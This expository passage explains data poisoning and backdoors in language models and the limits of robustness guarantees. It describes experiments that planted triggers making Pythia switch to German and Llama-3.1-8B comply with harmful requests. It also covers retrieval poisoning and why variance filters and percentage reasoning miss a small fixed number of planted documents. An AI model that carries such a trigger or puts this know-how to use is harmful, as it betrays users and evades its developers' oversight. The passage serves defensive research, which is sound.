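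Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they continued training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more of them when they put many into the same training step, possibly because the model has to train on poisoned data in a certain number of separate steps.

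They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model already trained as an assistant, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Without the trigger, the model still refused them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These results don't show that an attacker could plant a lasting backdoor in a commercial model. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and more complex ones might need more examples.

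### Counts and fractions

The same 250 documents are a much smaller fraction of a large training set than of a small one, so no single value of ε separates safe training sets from unsafe ones. A training set may become more dangerous as it grows, because it takes in text from more places where an attacker could plant something, but a defender who reasons in percentages will conclude that it is getting safer.

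Manoj and Blum's bound suggests that a fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, however large the clean data set. The bound grows with the VC dimension, and so normally with the size of the model, but Souly and colleagues found that the number needed did not clearly grow with model size. The bound is sufficient for any learner that fits its training data, so far fewer examples may be enough in practice.

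A bound on average performance guarantees little about performance on triggered inputs, even when ε is tiny. If a classifier errs on at most a fraction B of clean inputs, it errs on at most B/p of any group that makes up a fraction p of those inputs. If B = 0.001 and the trigger is a phrase that occurs in one text in a billion, B/p is a million, so the classifier could fail on every text containing the phrase and still satisfy the bound.

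Detection also gets harder. If the poisoned share is 0.00016% and clean data have variance 1 in some direction, the poisoned documents would have to be about 790 standard deviations from the mean in that direction to double the variance. A filter that checks only for excess variance would therefore miss most small groups of planted documents, unless the model greatly amplifies the trigger.

Certificates that cover a given number of changes to the training set, such as those from partition-and-vote, avoid part of the problem because they hold for each input separately, including inputs that contain the trigger. But to withstand 250 inserted documents, the winning answer must lead by more than 500 votes, which takes more than 500 models. If 500 models shared 260 billion tokens, each would get 520 million, enough for a 26-million-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter.

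Even this certificate guarantees only that the poisoned and clean training sets lead to the same answer on the triggered stop sign. Adding the yellow square could still change the answer, since the square might make a model trained on clean data misclassify the sign too.

Souly and colleagues point out that the defender has one advantage, because the attacker has to choose his documents first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model.

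### Prompts that contain a sample

Language models blur the two stages in another way. With in-context learning, the user puts a few solved examples in the prompt before a new case, and the model infers the rule while its parameters stay fixed. With retrieval, a search system finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. The examples or passages are both a sample to learn from and part of a test input.

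An attacker who plants one bad example among 20 acts entirely at test time, after training has fixed θ, but he still contaminates a sample, with ε = 0.05. The contamination fraction describes this attack better than a perturbation radius does, because the bad example can be completely different from the one it replaced.

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, combines the items in its input through attention, which computes weighted averages. Linear regression is the simplest test case. Suppose the prompt has ten examples (x, y), all equal to (1, 1), and asks for y at x = 1. An attention layer that averages the y values with equal weight returns the correct answer, 1. If an attacker changes one example to (1, 41), the layer returns (9 + 41)/10 = 5. The attacker can get any answer by choosing the false y value, so this procedure has a breakdown point of 1/n, like least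 squares.

The median of the ten ratios y/x would still be 1. A transformer with several layers could in principle learn something closer to a median, and training it on prompts with corrupted examples would reward that. But standard training uses clean prompts and rewards only accuracy on those. Even a rule that is robust to corrupted examples doesn't protect the new case, which the attacker can alter in the same prompt.

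Partition-and-vote can be applied to retrieved passages without training any new models. The system gives the model each passage in a separate prompt and takes a vote on the answers. If eight of ten passages lead to one answer and two to another, the majority answer still wins after an attacker replaces any two passages. This guarantee doesn't hold when the model reads all ten passages together, because a single passage could contain text that makes the model disregard the others.

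With separate prompts, the model can no longer answer questions that require facts from two passages. The vote also depends on the share of bad passages among those retrieved, which can be far higher than their share of the whole collection. An attacker who writes 250 documents about one narrow question might fill all ten retrieval places with them, even if the collection has 100 million documents. The contamination fraction would then be 0.00025% in the collection and 100% among the retrieved passages.

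### Guarantees for both stages

For a linear prediction x·β, one can simply combine the two guarantees. Suppose contamination moves the fitted coefficients by a Euclidean distance of at most s, and the adversary then moves x by at most r. The prediction changes by at most

(‖x‖ + r)s + r‖β‖,

where β is the vector of coefficients from clean data. With ‖x‖ = ‖β‖ = 1, s = 0.2 and r = 0.1, this is 0.32. Contamination alone could change the prediction by 0.2 and the perturbation alone by 0.1, so attacking both stages adds only 0.02.

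Backdoors do far more damage than this because s is not small. In the example with the trigger coordinate, the planted points moved one weight from 0 to 20. A guarantee that keeps all the parameters close to their clean values would have prevented that, but a guarantee about the average loss on clean data would not. Keeping the parameters close is hard to guarantee when the clean data never vary in some direction, because the data then contain no information about the weight in that direction.

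*Understanding Simultaneous Train and Test Robustness* (Awasthi, Balakrishnan and Vijayaraghavan, 2022) studies models other than this simple linear predictor. The learner receives a sample from a distribution within distance r₁ of the clean one, and the adversary tests the resulting model on the worst distribution within r₂ of the clean one. The learner succeeds if its loss is at most a constant times the lowest loss achievable by someone who knew the clean distribution.

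Suppose both distances limit how far any single point can move. Let R*(r) be the smallest robust risk that any model in the class achieves on the clean distribution at radius r. Awasthi and colleagues show that if the learner minimizes the worst-case loss at radius r₁ + r₂ around the corrupted distribution, her robust risk at r₂ on clean data is at most

R*(2r₁ + r₂).

As before, the triangle inequality guarantees that training at radius r₁ + r₂ around the corrupted distribution covers every allowed test distribution. This ball also lies inside the ball of radius 2r₁ + r₂ around the clean distribution, so the best model for the larger ball has worst-case performance at least as good on the smaller one.

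In the 401-coordinate example with r₁ = r₂ = 0.3, the learner trains at radius 0.6 and the guarantee depends on the best robust risk at 0.9. For linear classifiers, that risk is 13.6%, compared with 4.5% at 0.3. The bound is loose here, since training at 0.6 gave a robust risk of 4.5% in the attack considered earlier. For CIFAR-10, with both radii equal to 8/255, the bound would depend on the best possible robust risk at 24/255. The best networks already fail on about a quarter of the images at 8/255, so the bound probably has little practical value.

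This result does not account for sample size or running time. For linear classifiers, Awasthi and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that assumes clean inputs are normal with variance 1 in every direction. A robust linear classifier must concentrate its weight on few coordinates. For example, with 100 coordinates and an attack radius of 0.1 in the maximum norm, a perfectly accurate classifier that uses one coordinate fails under attack on 8% of inputs, while one that spreads its weight evenly over all 100 fails on 68%. The algorithm therefore limits the sum of the absolute weights while fitting the classifier.

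An extended version also tolerates replaced training points. Like the filter, it reweights the data to remove excess variance, but it checks only directions with a small sum of absolute weights. Its robust risk is within a constant factor of the best possible if ε is at most a small constant times the clean error of the best robust classifier. Awasthi and colleagues note that such a limit is unavoidable even without a test-time adversary. They don't give the constants. If the factor were 3, the guarantee would be useless whenever the best robust risk is above a third. The assumption about the inputs also rules out the kind of backdoor in the example, because it ensures that every direction has plenty of clean data.

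When the adversary replaces points at both stages, ordinary training does fairly well. If the adversary can replace a share ε₁ of the training distribution and ε₂ of the test distribution, the error is at most the best clean error plus 2ε₁ + ε₂. If both shares are 5%, the error is at most 15 percentage points above the best clean error. But this guarantee also permits backdoors, because an adversary who can put the trigger on only 5% of test inputs adds at most five points to the average error, even if the model fails on every input that carries it.

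For estimating a mean, the framework gives the θ that minimizes the average of (|x − θ| + r)², where r = r₁ + r₂. This estimate lies between the mean and the median. If the data are nine zeros and a ten, the estimate is 1 − 0.8r, which falls from 1 to 0 as r grows from 0 to 1.25. If the ten is replaced by a large K, the estimate is K/10 − 0.8r, so a single outlier can still move it arbitrarily far.

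### DRO that tolerates outliers

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes the worst expected loss over distributions near the observed one, has the same weakness. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) addresses it for data with both small shifts and outliers. The adversary may move the clean distribution by a Wasserstein distance of at most r and then replace a share ε of it, so a ball of radius r around the corrupted data usually does not contain the clean distribution.

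Their solution uses a distance from *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance*, which discards the most expensive share ε of the probability before measuring how far the rest has to move. Suppose nine of the ten thermometer readings are 0.1 too high and the tenth has become 1020.9. The ordinary Wasserstein-1 distance from the clean readings is about 100. With ε = 0.1, the new distance is 0.09. (It can also be 0 for two different distributions, so it isn't a distance in the strict mathematical sense.)

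Nietert and colleagues minimize the worst expected loss over all distributions within r of the observed one in this new distance. They admit only distributions with variance at most 1 in every direction. Without such a condition, the worst case could again include extreme outliers. If the best model's loss changes by at most L when a data point moves by 1, the excess risk on the clean distribution is at most of order

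L(r + √(dε)).

No method can do better in general. The guarantee covers only corrupted training data, since it applies to the risk on the clean distribution. But the learner can also protect against a later shift of size r₂ by using the radius r + r₂. The worst-case loss she minimizes is then an upper bound on her loss after any such shift, provided the shifted distribution also satisfies the variance condition.

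The main drawback is the term √(dε), which grows with the dimension d. With ε = 0.1, it is 1 for 10 coordinates and 32 for 10,000. The filter's error for a mean under the same variance condition is of order √ε, or 0.32, in any dimension. An ε share of the clean points may lie √(d/ε) from the centre. If they are spread over all directions, they cancel out in the mean, but a loss that depends on distance can change by √(dε) when an adversary removes them. If the best model depends on only k combinations of the coordinates, √(kε) replaces √(dε). For data with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the term shrinks to ε√(d + log(1/ε)), or 0.35 for 10 coordinates.

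The general theorem also needs a lot of data. The radius has to include the distance between the sample and the population, which is of order √d · n^(−1/d). With 10 coordinates and a million observations, that distance is still about 0.8, although smaller radii are enough in some well-behaved cases.

For suitable losses, the method is a convex optimization problem that standard software can solve. Nietert and colleagues tested it on linear regressions with 10 to 100 observations. They shifted every outcome by 0.1, and multiplied a tenth of the inputs by 8 and their outcomes by −64. Their method had a low excess risk as long as the ε they gave it was at least the true value. Ordinary DRO's excess risk grows without limit in this set-up as the outliers get larger. Running the filter first and then ordinary DRO around its result gives a risk bound that is far from optimal.

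To match the guarantee efficiently, the user must know r and either ε or the variance bound, up to constant factors. Upper limits on all three are also enough, but the guarantee then depends on those limits rather than the actual corruption. A developer who sets ε to 1% to be safe, when the true fraction is 0.00016%, gets only the guarantee for 1%.
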